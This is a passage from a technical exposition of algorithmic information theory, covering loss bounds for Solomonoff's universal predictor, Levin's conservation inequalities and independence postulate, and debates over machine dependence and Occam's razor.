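2. Multiply μ by 2^k on the continuations of these strings and give every other sequence probability zero. The total is still at most one. A program that has μ and k can approximate the result from below, because the rising lower bounds on M eventually reveal every string in the collection.
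3. By dominance, M is at least about 2^(−K(μ) − K(k)) times this new semimeasure. Choose k just below δ(x). Then M(xy) is at least about 2^(−K(μ) − K(k))·2^δ(x)·μ(xy). Dividing by M(x) = 2^δ(x)·μ(x) cancels the factor 2^δ(x) and leaves the bound K(μ) + K(k).
4. To improve K(μ) to K_*(μ|x), combine the semimeasures for all hypotheses into one. A hypothesis enters the sum only after the string has supplied enough bits for some program to compute it, and it enters with weight 2^(−length of that program). Along any one sequence, no program for one hypothesis can be the beginning of a program for another. By Kraft's inequality, the weights along the sequence therefore sum to at most one.

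Step 4 would fail with K(μ|x). Given a run of l zeros, one short program could output the source that prints l zeros and then ones. The same program works for every l, so infinitely many sources would enter the sum with the same weight and make it infinite.

The term K_*(μ|x) measures the information about μ that the past x does not yet provide. K(⌈δ(x)⌉) measures the information needed to specify how far the past has lowered μ's probability, so that a hypothesis in the mixture can undo the reduction. This term remains when δ(x) is negative, because the construction still uses the number. Before any data, the bound reduces to K(μ). If the sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ, δ stays between two fixed limits, so the bound does not grow with the length of the past.

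### A past that spells out the parameters

Suppose a source prints the bias of a coin and then tosses that coin forever. The bias has 1,000 binary digits with no pattern, and printing this header takes 1,021 bits in the self-delimiting code from the first section. The table compares the three bounds on future loss in bits, leaving out constants. For K of a number, it uses the general upper bound.

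| Past x | K(μ) + δ(x) | K(μ\|x) + K(l) | K_*(μ\|x) + K(⌈δ(x)⌉) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | about 1,000 | about 1,000 | about 1,000 |
| the header | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| header and typical tosses, about a trillion bits in all | 0 | 51 | 17 |
| the same length, but with 200 bits of misleading evidence | 200 | 51 | 17 |

The header sharply lowers all three bounds. A program can read the header and stop at its last bit, so K_*(μ|x) falls to a constant and stays there. M gives the header a probability of about 2^(−K(μ)), while μ gives it probability 1. So δ(x) is about −1,000, a number that takes at most 17 bits to describe. As the tosses accumulate, only the bound that contains K(l) gets worse.

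The posterior bound K(μ) + δ(x) is the best of the three when the data fully support μ. This includes the example that Chernov and colleagues use to show the strength of their theorem, the sequence that repeats n zeros followed by a 1. After the first 1, the length bound is K(n) and their theorem gives K(K(n)), but the posterior bound is constant because K(μ) and −δ(x) are both K(n) up to a constant. Their theorem is better when a long past is partly misleading, as in the table's last row. All three bounds hold at once, so a forecaster can use the smallest.

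### An unlucky start

Suppose a fair coin produces 750 zeros in its first 1,000 tosses. A predictor mixes only two hypotheses, with equal initial weights: the coin is fair, or it lands 0 with probability 3/4. These 1,000 tosses favour the biased hypothesis by about 189 bits. Each later toss reduces this lead by about 0.21 bits on average, so the two hypotheses return to even odds after roughly 910 more tosses. For most of that time, the predictor gives a 0 a probability near 3/4 instead of 1/2, a squared error of about 1/16 per toss. These squared errors add up to about 57.

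After the same start, M has a lower bound on its future error than the two-hypothesis predictor. K_* is constant for the fair coin, and δ(x) is about 189, a number that takes at most about 14 bits to describe. Ignoring constants, the expected sum of future squared errors is therefore at most about 5, which allows for about 80 predictions near 3/4 when the correct value is 1/2. M can do better because it includes hypotheses in which the coin changes. In one of them, the coin favours zeros for the first 1,000 tosses and is fair afterwards. This hypothesis fits the unlucky start and still predicts the later tosses correctly, and specifying the changeover takes only a few more bits.

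### Bounds on the next bit

A bound on the sum of future errors does not determine how large the next one will be. For independent tosses of a coin whose bias θ is computable, Hutter gives a bound on the expected error of each prediction but leaves the proof to later work. If the predictor mixes only such coins, with weights 2^(−K(θ)), its expected error at step n is at most a constant times K(θ)/n.

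For M, which allows every computable source, he could prove only a much weaker result. Let x be the first n bits of a sequence, and let Km(x) be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with x. Then, up to constant factors, the probability that M gave to the wrong value of the nth bit lies between

2^(−K(n)) and 2^(2Km(x) − K(n)).

The lower limit comes from altering programs. A routine placed in front of any program that prints the first n − 1 bits can run it to that point, print the wrong bit and halt. The routine needs only the number n, so it adds K(n) bits plus a constant. Every program that prints the past bits has such an altered version, so M can never become more certain of the next bit than the lower limit allows.

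The upper limit comes from considering strings that match the sequence until their last symbol, where they differ from it. No such string is the beginning of another, so M's probabilities for them sum to at most one. The coding theorem then implies that M assigns the string that differs at step n a probability of at most about 2^(Km(x) − K(n)). Dividing by M's probability for the correct past, which is at least 2^(−Km(x)), gives an upper limit of about 2^(2Km(x) − K(n)) on the conditional probability of an error at step n.

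For a sequence with a 40-bit program, the upper limit is 2^(80 − K(n)), which is below 1 only if K(n) exceeds 80. Ignoring constants, that requires n to be at least about 2^68, or 3 × 10^20. Because the program is 40 bits long, M gives the correct bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 40 times in all.

Hutter's bound on future loss contains K(μ|x) + K(l). He notes that no comparable bound was known for other priors or hypothesis classes. The posterior bound applies to any Bayesian mixture, but it does not express future loss in terms of the information x contains about μ.

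### Later results

Chernov and colleagues left open which sequences make the expected future loss tend to zero as the past grows, but suggested that all μ-random sequences might. This is false if "random" means Martin-Löf random. Future loss can tend to zero only where M's predictions converge, and Lattimore and Hutter proved in 2013 that every universal mixture fails to converge on some such random sequence. The expected future loss still tends to zero with μ-probability 1.

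They also expected K_*(μ|x) to fall below a constant independent of μ for most sequences, once x is long enough. That would mean the data eventually contain an almost complete description of the source, in a form that a short program can read without knowing where the data end.

Chernov and colleagues conjectured that their alternative definitions of K_* agree up to a constant, as the coding theorem shows for ordinary complexity. Later results by Mikhail Andreev, reported by Shen, show that the corresponding definitions do not agree when the data tape has no end marker, which counts against the conjecture in its full form. The prediction theorem does not depend on the conjecture, because its proof uses one specific definition. It is unclear whether anyone has since tightened the theorem.

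## Why computation and chance cannot create shared information

Data can make a hypothesis 2^k times more probable only if they share about k bits with it. Two strings may share information because one influenced the other or because both came from a common source. They might also agree by luck, or someone might process one to make it resemble the other. Levin proved that computation adds at most a constant to shared information and that luck rarely adds much. He announced these results, the conservation inequalities, in 1974 and proved them for finished strings in his 1984 paper. That paper uses natural logarithms, but the versions below are in bits.

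### Processing a string

If f is a computable function that returns a value on x, then for every string y

I(f(x):y) ≤ I(x:y), up to a constant that depends on f.

The constant depends on f because a program can contain information of its own. If f ignores x and prints a stored copy of y, its output shares K(y) bits with y, but its program also needs about K(y) bits.

The proof uses an inequality that holds for any three strings, up to a constant:

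K(v,x,y) ≤ K(v,x) + K(v,y) − K(v).

We can describe x and y by giving a shortest program v* for v, then describing x and y separately with v* as input. By the chain rule, the three parts take K(v), K(v,x) − K(v) and K(v,y) − K(v) bits, so K(x,y) ≤ K(v,x) + K(v,y) − K(v). Now let v be f(x). Since x determines v, we can replace K(v,x) with K(x), which gives K(x,y) ≤ K(x) + K(v,y) − K(v). Rearranging and adding K(y) to both sides gives I(v:y) ≤ I(x:y).

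Kolmogorov's original 1965 expression, K(x) − K(x|y), does not obey this law. Levin notes that it can rise even when f only cuts off half of x. For example, let y be one of the million-bit strings of Bauwens and Shen from the section on conditional probability, let k be K(y), and let x be the pair (y,k). By Gács's lemma, K(x) equals K(y), but computing k from y still takes about 20 bits, so the expression gives K(y) − 20. If we discard k, only y remains, and the expression rises to K(y).

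The law also requires that the computation finish. Vereshchagin (2019), in *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974*, describes a machine that receives a number n, prints it, and then runs all programs of at most n bits in parallel, printing the output of each one that halts. The machine's output eventually contains every string of complexity at most n, so it has a complexity of about n or more. For n = 1,000,000, an input of at most about 29 bits leads to an output with a complexity of about a million bits or more. But the machine never halts, and nothing marks the last entry. Someone who stops it after t steps gets a string that is computable from n and t. If t is large enough for the list to be complete, t itself has a complexity of nearly a million bits, so the extra information comes from t.

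### Sharing by luck

Suppose a computable distribution p generates x, while y is a fixed string. The average of 2^I(x:y) is, up to a constant factor, the sum over all x of

p(x) · m(x,y) / (m(x)·m(y)).

By dominance, p(x)/m(x) is at most about 2^K(p). The remaining factor is m(x,y)/m(y), and its sum over all x is at most a constant, because the sum of m(x,y) over x equals m(y) up to a constant factor. The average of 2^I(x:y) is therefore at most about 2^K(p). A quantity that is never negative exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c, so

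the probability that I(x:y) ≥ k is at most about 2^(K(p)−k).

If K(p) is 20 and k is 50, the limit is 2^(−30), or about one in a billion, apart from a constant factor. The length of x affects this limit only through K(p), so a trillion coin tosses are hardly more likely than a thousand to share 50 bits with y.

The limit can't be much lower. If y is a typical string of 50 bits, then 50 coin tosses produce y itself with probability 2^(−50). When they do, they share about 50 bits of information with y.

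Now let y be a hypothesis h that someone wrote down before seeing the data. If the data x come from a source p with a 20-bit description, the chance that they make h at least 2^50 times more probable is at most about one in a billion. This bound also follows from applying Markov's inequality to the update factor μ_h(x)/m(x). The factor's average under p is at most about 2^K(p), because p(x)/m(x) is at most about 2^K(p) and the values of μ_h sum to one.

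If h is the true source, K(p) equals K(h), and the bound allows the full update of 2^K(h), which typical data can approach. The bound therefore limits only support that the source does not explain.

It also requires h to be fixed in advance. Anyone who has seen a record of 1,000 tosses can write a hypothesis that shares all 1,000 bits with it. Testing many fixed hypotheses multiplies the limit by their number. With a million hypotheses and the same figures as before, the probability that at least one shares 50 bits with the data is at most about one in a thousand.

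### Adding random data to a string

The general inequality covers a string x that may already share information with y. If a computable distribution generates an additional string z, then

average of 2^I((x,z):y) ≤ 2^I(x:y), up to a constant factor.

Levin's proof extends the calculation above. Let φ be the distribution of z. The average on the left is the sum over z of φ(z)·m(x,y,z)/(m(x,z)·m(y)). By dominance, φ(z)·m(x) is at most a constant times m(x,z), so φ(z)/m(x,z) is at most a constant times 1/m(x). The sum of m(x,y,z) over z is at most a constant times m(x,y). The average is therefore at most a constant times m(x,y)/(m(x)·m(y)), which is 2^I(x:y). Vereshchagin states the inequality for distributions that may depend on x, as when an experimenter uses earlier results to choose the next random trial.

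A random addition therefore raises the shared information I by j bits with probability at most about 2^(−j). This is much stronger than a limit on the average number of bits gained. A one-in-a-thousand chance of gaining 1,000 bits would add only one bit on average, but it would multiply the average of 2^I by about 2^990.

Together, the two inequalities cover any process that mixes computation with chance. If a fixed rule runs for t steps, the whole run is one computable function that can be described by the rule and t alone, so a long process need not add a new constant at every step.

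### Infinite sequences

Some of the most interesting applications concern infinite sequences, such as the list of all programs that halt. Comparing the first n bits of two such sequences and taking the largest value of I over all n does not give a useful measure of their shared information. Vereshchagin points out that this value is infinite even for two sequences of zeros. Two strings of n zeros share the K(n) bits that specify n, and K(n) has no upper limit. The comparison also depends on alignment, since inserting a zero before every bit of one sequence moves its bits to later positions without changing its information.

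Levin instead extends the deficiency of independence he uses for finished strings. He defines I(α:β) as the randomness deficiency of the pair (α,β) for the product distribution M(x)·M(y).

Randomness tests are harder to define for the universal semimeasure M because M is not computable. For a computable distribution, a test is a function that a program can approximate from below. Its average is at most one, so a large value is surprising. No program can check these averages under M, so Levin uses an auxiliary infinite sequence to list the lower bounds that define a test. He sets the test to zero if its average is above one, then averages the tests' values over auxiliary sequences that M generates.

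His 1974 definition is easier to state:

2^I(α:β) = the sum, over all finite x and y, of m(x|α)·m(y|β)·2^I(x:y).

One machine reads α and prints x, another reads β and prints y, and the formula averages 2^I(x:y) over their outputs. On finite strings it agrees with the ordinary I up to a constant. Vereshchagin published the first proof that it obeys the probabilistic inequality. He also shows that if a program p computes α, then α shares at most K(p) bits with any sequence, up to a constant, so the sequence of zeros shares almost no information with any sequence. Levin (2013), in *Forbidden Information*, calls this extension of I the smallest that satisfies conservation. His definition through M gives larger values.

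*Enumerable Distributions, Randomness, Dependence* (Levin, 2012) gives a simpler expression for the information shared by two Martin-Löf random sequences α and β: the largest value of K(x) − K(x|α) − K(x|β) over all finite strings x. If α and β begin with the same 600 coin tosses and continue separately, we can take x to be those tosses. Describing x takes about 600 bits on its own but very few given either sequence, so the expression gives about 600.

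### Two laws that imply all the others

Probability theory lets us predict that an outcome will have any one chosen property of probability 1, but not that it will have all such properties at once. For example, an infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability 1 of differing from any given sequence, but it cannot differ from every sequence, because it cannot differ from itself. In Levin's example, a lottery director's son wins the main prize ten years in a row. If people notice the pattern only afterwards, classical probability theory gives them no rigorous ground for suspicion.

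Levin replaces the unlimited list of properties that hold with probability 1 with two laws. Under the law of randomness, an outcome of a process with distribution μ is random for μ, in Martin-Löf's sense if μ is computable. Under the law of independence, the outcome shares only finite information with any sequence β chosen beforehand. Levin proves that for every set of sequences with μ-probability zero, there is a β such that each member either violates the law of randomness or shares infinite information with β. Every law that holds with probability 1 therefore follows from these two.

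This applies to the sequences that are random for a fair coin but on which M's predictions fail to converge. Their combined probability is zero, so a single sequence β shares infinite information with all of them. They satisfy the law of randomness, so excluding them also requires independence from β.

The law of independence does not involve μ, so Levin could propose it for every sequence found in nature, including those with no known distribution.

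### The independence postulate

Levin's proposal, in its 2013 form, concerns a sequence X that an n-bit mathematical statement defines and a sequence Y that a k-bit instruction locates in the physical world. The independence postulate is that

I(X:Y) < k + n + c

for some small constant c. The instruction might be a bibliographical reference or a network address. For example, Y could be the library of all mathematical publications and X the set of true arithmetical statements of under ten billion symbols. Both are enormous, but they have short descriptions, so the postulate implies that they share very little.

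The bound has to include both the length of the address and the length of the mathematical statement. A large enough collection of random strings contains any given 1,000-bit string, but locating that string takes an address of about 1,000 bits. Similarly, a long mathematical statement can contain a physical record in full.

Levin supports the postulate with an argument from physics. Scientists explain processes by reducing them to simpler ones combined with computable and random transformations, and the conservation inequalities apply to both kinds of transformation. Physicists also assume that the universe evolved from the random motion of hot plasma according to computable equations. If so, there was little information about any particular mathematical sequence at the start, and no later process could have added much.

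*Forbidden Information* argues that if some complicated process produced unlimited information about a mathematical target, one of its elementary components would too, and computation and chance could not explain that component further. Levin concedes that no one can rule out such components. For instance, a physical constant whose digits solved the halting problem would contradict no theorem. He proposes to exclude them by postulate, just as physicists exclude machines that generate power from uniform heat.

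The postulate is therefore not a theorem. Levin compares it to the Church–Turing thesis, which in its physical form holds that nature can generate only computable sequences. He says that neither can be proved because the physical world is not a mathematical object. His argument also depends on the assumptions of the physics behind it, and the proven inequalities apply only if the laws and the initial distribution are computable. *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes* (2014) notes that Levin does not fully specify what it means to locate something in the physical world.

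For finite records, the postulate is stronger than the Church–Turing thesis, which excludes no finite string because every finite string is computable. When X and Y are the same string, the postulate implies that no string with a short address has a mathematical definition much shorter than its shortest program. The postulate also limits partial information about a target, whereas the thesis concerns only generating the complete target.

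### Information about halting

Let H be the infinite sequence that records which programs halt, and let Ω be the probability that the self-delimiting machine halts when coin tosses supply its program. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to decide which programs of up to n bits halt. We run all programs in parallel until the total probability of those that have halted reaches the number given by these digits. Any program of up to n bits that is still running will never halt, because its probability would raise the total above what the digits allow.

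The first n digits of Ω have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant, but they can be defined mathematically using only the number n and a fixed text. *Some Implications of the Independence Postulate for Physics* (2023) concludes that their physical address must have at least n bits, apart from a term of order log n. For 1,000 digits, the address would be about as long as the digits themselves.

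Epstein measures the information that H has about a finite string x by I(x;H) = K(x) − K(x|H), and calls x exotic if I(x;H) is large. Vereshchagin proves that this definition agrees with Levin's 1974 definition up to a constant. Exotic strings are rare. Since 2^I(x;H) equals m(x|H)/m(x) up to a constant factor, the average of 2^I(x;H) under m is at most about the sum of m(x|H) over all x, which is at most one. Because m dominates every computable source p, the probability that p generates a string with I(x;H) ≥ k is at most about 2^(K(p)−k). Epstein also proves that no computable function can raise I(x;H) by more than a constant.

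A limit computation can break the conservation law. Given the number n, for example, such a procedure can print the first n digits of Ω by revising them as the lower bounds on Ω rise. The input shares very little with those digits, but the final output shares about n bits with them. Epstein limits the damage. If B is a limit computable function, then

I(B(x):y) ≤ I(x:y) + I((x,y);H), up to a constant that depends on B.

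Limit computation can therefore create shared information only if the pair (x,y) is exotic. In the example, y is the string of Ω's digits, which is as exotic as a string of its length can be. If both strings are physical records and a k-bit instruction locates the pair, the postulate keeps the last term below about k, so even an idealised machine that could wait for a limit computation's final answer would find little new information in one record about the other.

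The same quantity limits what universal prediction loses by leaving out uncomputable hypotheses. Let ν be a distribution on finished strings that a program can approximate from below with the help of H. When the machine has H as input, m dominates ν, and returning to ordinary m costs I(x;H) bits. So, up to a constant,

−log m(x) ≤ −log ν(x) + K(ν|H) + I(x;H).

If the program for ν has 50 bits and the record has a 200-bit address, ν can beat m by at most about 250 bits, however long the record is. This bound follows from Epstein's definition, dominance and the postulate. The bound eases the worry that nature may not be restricted to computable sources, but only for those who accept the postulate.

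### Completing arithmetic

Gödel proved that no program can list a consistent set of axioms that extends ordinary arithmetic and settles every arithmetical statement. He still hoped that mathematicians could settle any clear yes-or-no question by repeatedly recognising new axioms, in a way that no machine could imitate. His theorem does not rule this out, because it applies only to axioms that a program can list.

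A task can be possible even if no algorithm can perform it. No program can print infinitely many strings that resist compression to half their length, but rolling dice can produce them with near certainty. Levin describes an artificial theory that has no computable completion, although random choices between pairs of axioms complete it with probability 99%. *Forbidden Information* examines whether chance, insight or any other physical process could likewise complete arithmetic.

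Let u be a universal program for yes-or-no questions, which answers some inputs and runs forever on others. A completion of u answers every input and agrees with u wherever u answers. A complete and consistent extension of arithmetic would provide one, since it would decide for each input whether u answers yes. Levin proves that if U is a completion of u on all inputs of n bits, then, up to a constant,

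I(U : first n + K(n) digits of Ω) ≥ n − K(K(n)|n).

For n = 1,000, the subtracted term is only a few bits, so every completion on inputs of that length shares nearly 1,000 bits of information with the digits of Ω.

The proof uses an opponent similar to Putnam's.

1. A program P goes through the n-bit inputs in order. At each one it computes rising lower bounds on the universal probability of the completions that agree with its answers so far.
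2. When the completions that answer yes to the current input exceed a total of 2^(−n), P answers no and so excludes them. It treats completions that answer no in the same way.
3. Each answer removes more than 2^(−n) from a total of at most one. P therefore cannot answer all 2^n inputs and gets stuck at some input z. All the completions of P then have a combined probability of at most 2 × 2^(−n).
4. A machine that has z as input can multiply the probability of each of these completions by 2^(n−1), and their total remains at most one. Every completion of P is thus about n bits easier to describe given z, so it shares about n bits with z.
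5. The universal program u can imitate P, so a completion of u contains a completion of P. The input z is the end point of a process that only moves forward, and enough digits of Ω determine where it stops.

The theorem seems to conflict with an observation by Laurent Bienvenu that, for some completions U, describing the first n digits of Ω still takes about n bits even given U. Levin resolves the conflict by distinguishing a string from its shortest program. Extracting the shared information from U also requires K(U), the length of that program. Restricted to n-bit inputs, U is a string of 2^n bits, so finding K(U) from U can itself take about n additional bits of information.

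The conservation inequalities imply that a program with access to coin tosses completes u on all n-bit inputs with probability at most 2^(−n), up to a small correction. Tossing coins is therefore no better than guessing the digits of Ω. Levin needs the postulate to rule out human insight as well. It implies that if a k-bit instruction locates the axioms that mathematicians have accepted, those axioms share little more than k bits with the digits of Ω. The axioms must then be inconsistent or leave undecided some statement not much longer than k bits.

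### Exact values of M and approximations to them

The same reasoning applies to M. M(1) is the probability that the universal machine's output begins with a 1. If the tosses begin with a certain prefix q, the machine runs the tosses after q as a self-delimiting program and prints a 1 if that program halts. This case contributes 2^(−length of q)·Ω to M(1), and a program can approximate the rest of M(1) from below. According to results that Levin cites, adding such a number to a positive multiple of Ω gives a sum with random digits. The first n binary digits of M(1) therefore have a complexity of at least n, up to a constant, although a short mathematical statement defines them.

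By the postulate, a physical copy of those digits needs an address of nearly n bits. A device with a short address therefore could not supply as many exact digits of M(1) as its user requested, whether it worked by computation, chance or an unknown physical effect. Since M(1) is also M's prediction for the first bit, such a device could not issue exact predictions even for that bit.

A computer can still approximate M from below. The lower bound it reaches after t steps is computable from t, so that bound shares at most about K(t) bits with Ω or any other sequence. The postulate also allows a device to hold a few correct digits of M(1), because its limit on shared information includes a constant and the length of the address, but it provides no way to verify those digits.

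For typical data, we can approximate M on much longer records if we accept an error of a constant factor. Levin calls a sequence complete if some computable measure μ agrees with M on all its beginnings up to a constant factor. Computing μ then gives M to the same accuracy. Any computable measure generates complete sequences with probability 1. For the coin that lands 1 three times in four, with its 40-bit prefix, M(x) stays between 2^(−40)·μ(x) and 2^10·μ(x) for every beginning x of the sequence, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−10). For a record of a million tosses, −log μ(x) is about 811,000 bits, and −log M(x) is then at most 40 bits larger or 10 bits smaller.

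Physical sequences need not be complete, but Levin shows that they are close to complete if the postulate holds. If α is independent of a sequence from which halting can be decided, then some sequence τ makes the pair (α,τ) complete while keeping the pair independent of the halting sequence. In his construction, τ records how long each term of α took to compute. The output together with these times can therefore have a computable approximation to its universal probability even if the output alone does not.

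These results guarantee that a suitable μ exists but don't identify it, so someone who doesn't know the source still has to find μ from the data.

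## What depends on the choice of universal machine

The universal machine sets the initial weight that M gives each hypothesis, which affects how soon M finds the source of the data. By the invariance theorem, two universal machines' weights for a hypothesis differ by at most a constant factor, but a machine's designer can make this factor as large as they like.

### A one-bit program for any hypothesis

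Let ν be any computable measure, and let U be a universal machine on which some other source μ has a 40-bit program. The first section described a universal machine with a one-bit program for a chosen string, and a machine V can favour ν in the same way. If its first bit is 0, V uses the remaining tosses to generate a sequence from ν, and if it is 1, V passes them to U. So

M_V(x) = ½ν(x) + ½M_U(x).

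If ν generates the data, the expected sum of squared errors is now at most ½ ln 2, about 0.35. Favouring one hypothesis in this way barely raises the error bounds for the others. For example, the program for μ has grown to 41 bits, but its bound rises only from 13.9 to 14.2.

To penalize the other hypotheses, the designer has to lengthen the prefix that selects U. Suppose V reads bits until it finds either a 0, which selects ν, or k ones in a row, which select U. Then ν keeps its one-bit program, and every program of U becomes k bits longer.

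| Ones needed to reach U | Weight of ν | Error bound if ν is the source | Error bound if μ is the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.35 | 14.2 |
| 10 | 1,023/1,024 | 0.0005 | 17.3 |
| 1,000 | almost 1 | almost 0 | 360 |

These are upper limits, and the actual errors depend on where ν and μ disagree. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses a well-known example of disagreement from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if someone has observed it and it is green, or if no one has yet and it is blue. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, the grue hypothesis has the shorter program, even though the green one looks simpler.

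Let ν predict 1,000 zeros followed by ones forever, and suppose that M_U gives long runs of zeros a probability of about 2^(−10). With the first version of V, which needs a single 1 to reach U, M_V gives a probability of about 0.999 that the 1,001st bit is a 1 after 1,000 zeros. If that bit is a zero instead, ν is ruled out and M_V makes the same predictions as M_U from then on. M_V loses about one bit on the first 1,000 zeros and about 10 more on the next zero, for a total of about 11 bits, compared with about 10 for M_U. The convergence theorem holds on both machines, but it does not determine which prediction of the 1,001st bit to trust.

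A designer can tailor a machine to longer stretches in the same way. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a result that universal measures can distribute their probability arbitrarily over the strings of any fixed length. But no machine can favour every hypothesis, because the weights sum to at most one, so at most 1,024 hypotheses can have a weight of 2^(−10) or more.

### The machine as prior information

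Universal machines and computable weightings of the hypotheses define the same class of predictors, so Sterkenburg treats choosing a machine as equivalent to choosing a Bayesian prior. The theory of shared information makes this more precise. Let v be a description of the machine V, written for U. The regret bound of Ebtekar and colleagues applies to any predictor that U can run from a description, and M_V is one of these. So, up to a constant that depends only on U,

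log(M_V(x)/M_U(x)) ≤ the information that v contains about x.

A machine can predict the data x k bits better than U only if its design v contains about k bits of information about x. This information is the number of bits by which M_U's loss on x would fall if U were also given v.

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010) uses an extreme version of the first section's machine, which prints a chosen record of coin tosses after reading a single 0. His machine has a record of a million tosses built into its design. Someone designing the machine before the tosses could have included the correct record only by luck, which is extremely unlikely by the conservation inequalities.

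The inequality is one-sided. A machine that is unusually good for some data must contain information about them, but a machine can be bad for reasons unrelated to the data. For example, a designer who knows nothing about the data can make a bad machine by putting 1,000 useless bits in front of every program of U.

### Does M justify Occam's razor?

Many writers take Solomonoff induction to show why simple hypotheses deserve preference. Their argument runs as follows.

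1. M gives a string more probability the shorter its programs are, so it favours continuations that keep the whole sequence compressible.
2. By the invariance theorem, compressibility is an objective measure of simplicity, up to a constant.
3. M's predictions converge to the correct ones whenever a computable measure generates the data.
4. A preference for simplicity therefore leads to correct predictions.

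Hutter has defended this view for many years. *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) calls Kolmogorov complexity a universal objective measure and describes science as the application of Occam's razor. Rathmanner and Hutter claim that the universal distribution can provide a basis for the razor, according to Mingard and colleagues in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023). They also connect the equal probability of equally long programs with the principle of indifference, which treats possibilities alike when nothing distinguishes them. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi write in their textbook that the approach "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction. They stress that it keeps every theory that is consistent with the observations, a principle they name after Epicurus.

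Hutter's *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)* (2009) gives a different argument. It assumes that the universe is computable and that ours is a random draw from the programs, up to some large length L, that reproduce what we have observed. Adding bits that a program never reads does not change its output, so a 10-bit program accounts for about 2^(L−10) inputs of length L, while a 50-bit program accounts for only 2^(L−50). Uniform sampling therefore favours short programs. This derives Occam's razor from an assumption that does not mention simplicity, but the draw is uniform over the inputs of one particular machine, so the result still depends on the choice of machine. On V, for example, half of all inputs begin with 0 and generate ν.

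Sterkenburg objects to the step from convergence to simplicity. As Mingard and colleagues summarize it, he argued in 2016 that the reasoning reduces to an assumption of effectiveness, meaning computability. Convergence requires only that a computable source have positive weight, whether or not the weights follow program length, and the source's computability is already a premise of the argument.

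His 2026 chapter also disputes the claim that M favors simplicity in any independent sense. Every predictor has a matching code that describes a string x in about −log₂ P(x) bits, where P(x) is the probability the predictor assigns to x. Every predictor, including the grue predictor, therefore assigns higher probability to strings with shorter descriptions in its own code.

A limited form of Occam's razor survives the objection. The universal semimeasure m dominates every weighting that a program can approximate from below, so any such weighting gives hypothesis number i at most C·2^(−K(i)), where C depends on the weighting. It follows, though neither side puts it in these terms, that no admissible prior can give large weights to complex hypotheses in general. However, C can be large enough to promote any finite set of hypotheses, and a weighting can give a simple hypothesis far less than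 2^(−K(i)). M therefore supports Occam's razor for all but finitely many hypotheses, but it doesn't determine which of two particular hypotheses a scientist should choose.

Sterkenburg then looks for a justification that does not require nature to be computable. If M were usable and did nearly as well as every other usable method, it would be the best choice whatever nature was like. Hans Reichenbach defended induction in a similar way, arguing that it succeeds if any method does.

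M meets the first half of this condition because of its loss bound, but it fails the second half because its predictions are only limit computable. Admitting all limit-computable methods does not help, because Putnam's argument also applies to them once the opponent can consult a list of which programs halt. The same problem recurs at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of uncomputable functions. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

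This is a decisive objection to recommending M as a method. The loss bound still holds, so one can compare methods against M as a theoretical standard.

### Neth's dilemma

Defenders have a standard answer to each of the two main complaints. To the complaint about machine dependence, they reply that predictors based on different machines converge. Rathmanner and Hutter discuss this reply, and Neth derives the convergence from a 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. The theorem concerns two probability measures, the first of which gives positive probability only to events that the second also considers possible. With probability 1 according to the first measure, the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event then tends to zero as data accumulate. (Neth applies the theorem to normalised versions of M, although dominance holds between the unnormalised ones.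 For data from a computable source the conclusion is safe anyway, because both predictors converge to the source.)

The reply concerns the long run. Neth notes that it gives no reason to expect the next emerald to be green after any finite number of green ones, but grants for the sake of argument that eventual agreement is a valuable kind of objectivity.

When critics object that M is not computable, defenders reply that we can approximate it, for instance by searching for short programs only up to a time limit. Neth argues that this reply undermines the earlier one, that shared evidence brings different priors into agreement. Any such approximation is a computable probability measure p, and by Putnam's argument there is a computable sequence to which p gives probability zero. Another approximation p′ may give that sequence positive probability. The two then disagree about what is possible,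 so the Blackwell–Dubins theorem no longer applies. By a 2018 theorem of Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, p′ must then give positive probability to the event that shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

For example, let p be the fair coin, and let p′ divide its initial probability equally between the fair coin and the hypothesis that every bit is 0. After 20 zeros, p′ assigns the all-zero hypothesis about a million times the probability it assigns the coin, while p still predicts each bit with probability 1/2. The disagreement grows with more zeros. An unending run of zeros has probability 0 under p but initial probability 1/2 under p′.

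If we accepted only approximations that agree about what is possible, they would all exclude some of the same computable sequences. Neth objects that this adds an assumption about the world beyond computability, which Solomonoff prediction was supposed to avoid. Its defender must therefore give up either the guarantee of agreement or the claim that M can guide actual reasoners.

The dilemma holds as a claim about guarantees, but it does not show that two sensible approximations will diverge on data anyone is likely to meet. If both are mixtures that include the true source, both converge to it, and Putnam's sequences cause no trouble. Whether both mixtures include the source, though, is an empirical question that M's universality was meant to make unnecessary.

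### Müller's search for a preferred machine

Unnatural machines all seem to be hard to imitate. The machine that prints the million tosses after one bit needs only one bit to imitate an ordinary machine, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Müller tried to turn this asymmetry into a probability distribution over machines, which would allow one to average over machines instead of choosing one.

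His construction is a random walk from one computer to another. A computer that has read a bit behaves from then on like some other computer, so each bit is a step in the walk. Each bit is chosen at random unless only one of the two choices leads to a universal computer, in which case the walk takes that one. If the walk settled into stable long-run frequencies, computers that are hard to imitate would have low frequencies.

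A random walk among universal computers does not settle into fixed long-run probabilities. Müller shows this with a series of universal computers V₁, V₂, V₃ and so on. Vᵢ reads i random bits and becomes a fixed universal computer if they are all 0, and Vᵢ₊₁ otherwise. The probability of continuing along the series is 1/2 at the first stage, 3/4 at the second and 7/8 at the third, and the product of all these factors is about 0.289. A walk that starts at V₁ has at least that probability of never returning, which rules out a stationary distribution. Müller compares the series to a computer virus, since each member mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

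The walk does have stable frequencies if we restrict the set to computers that reset to one fixed universal computer whenever a chosen string appears in the input. But those frequencies still depend on the choice of reset string and fixed computer.

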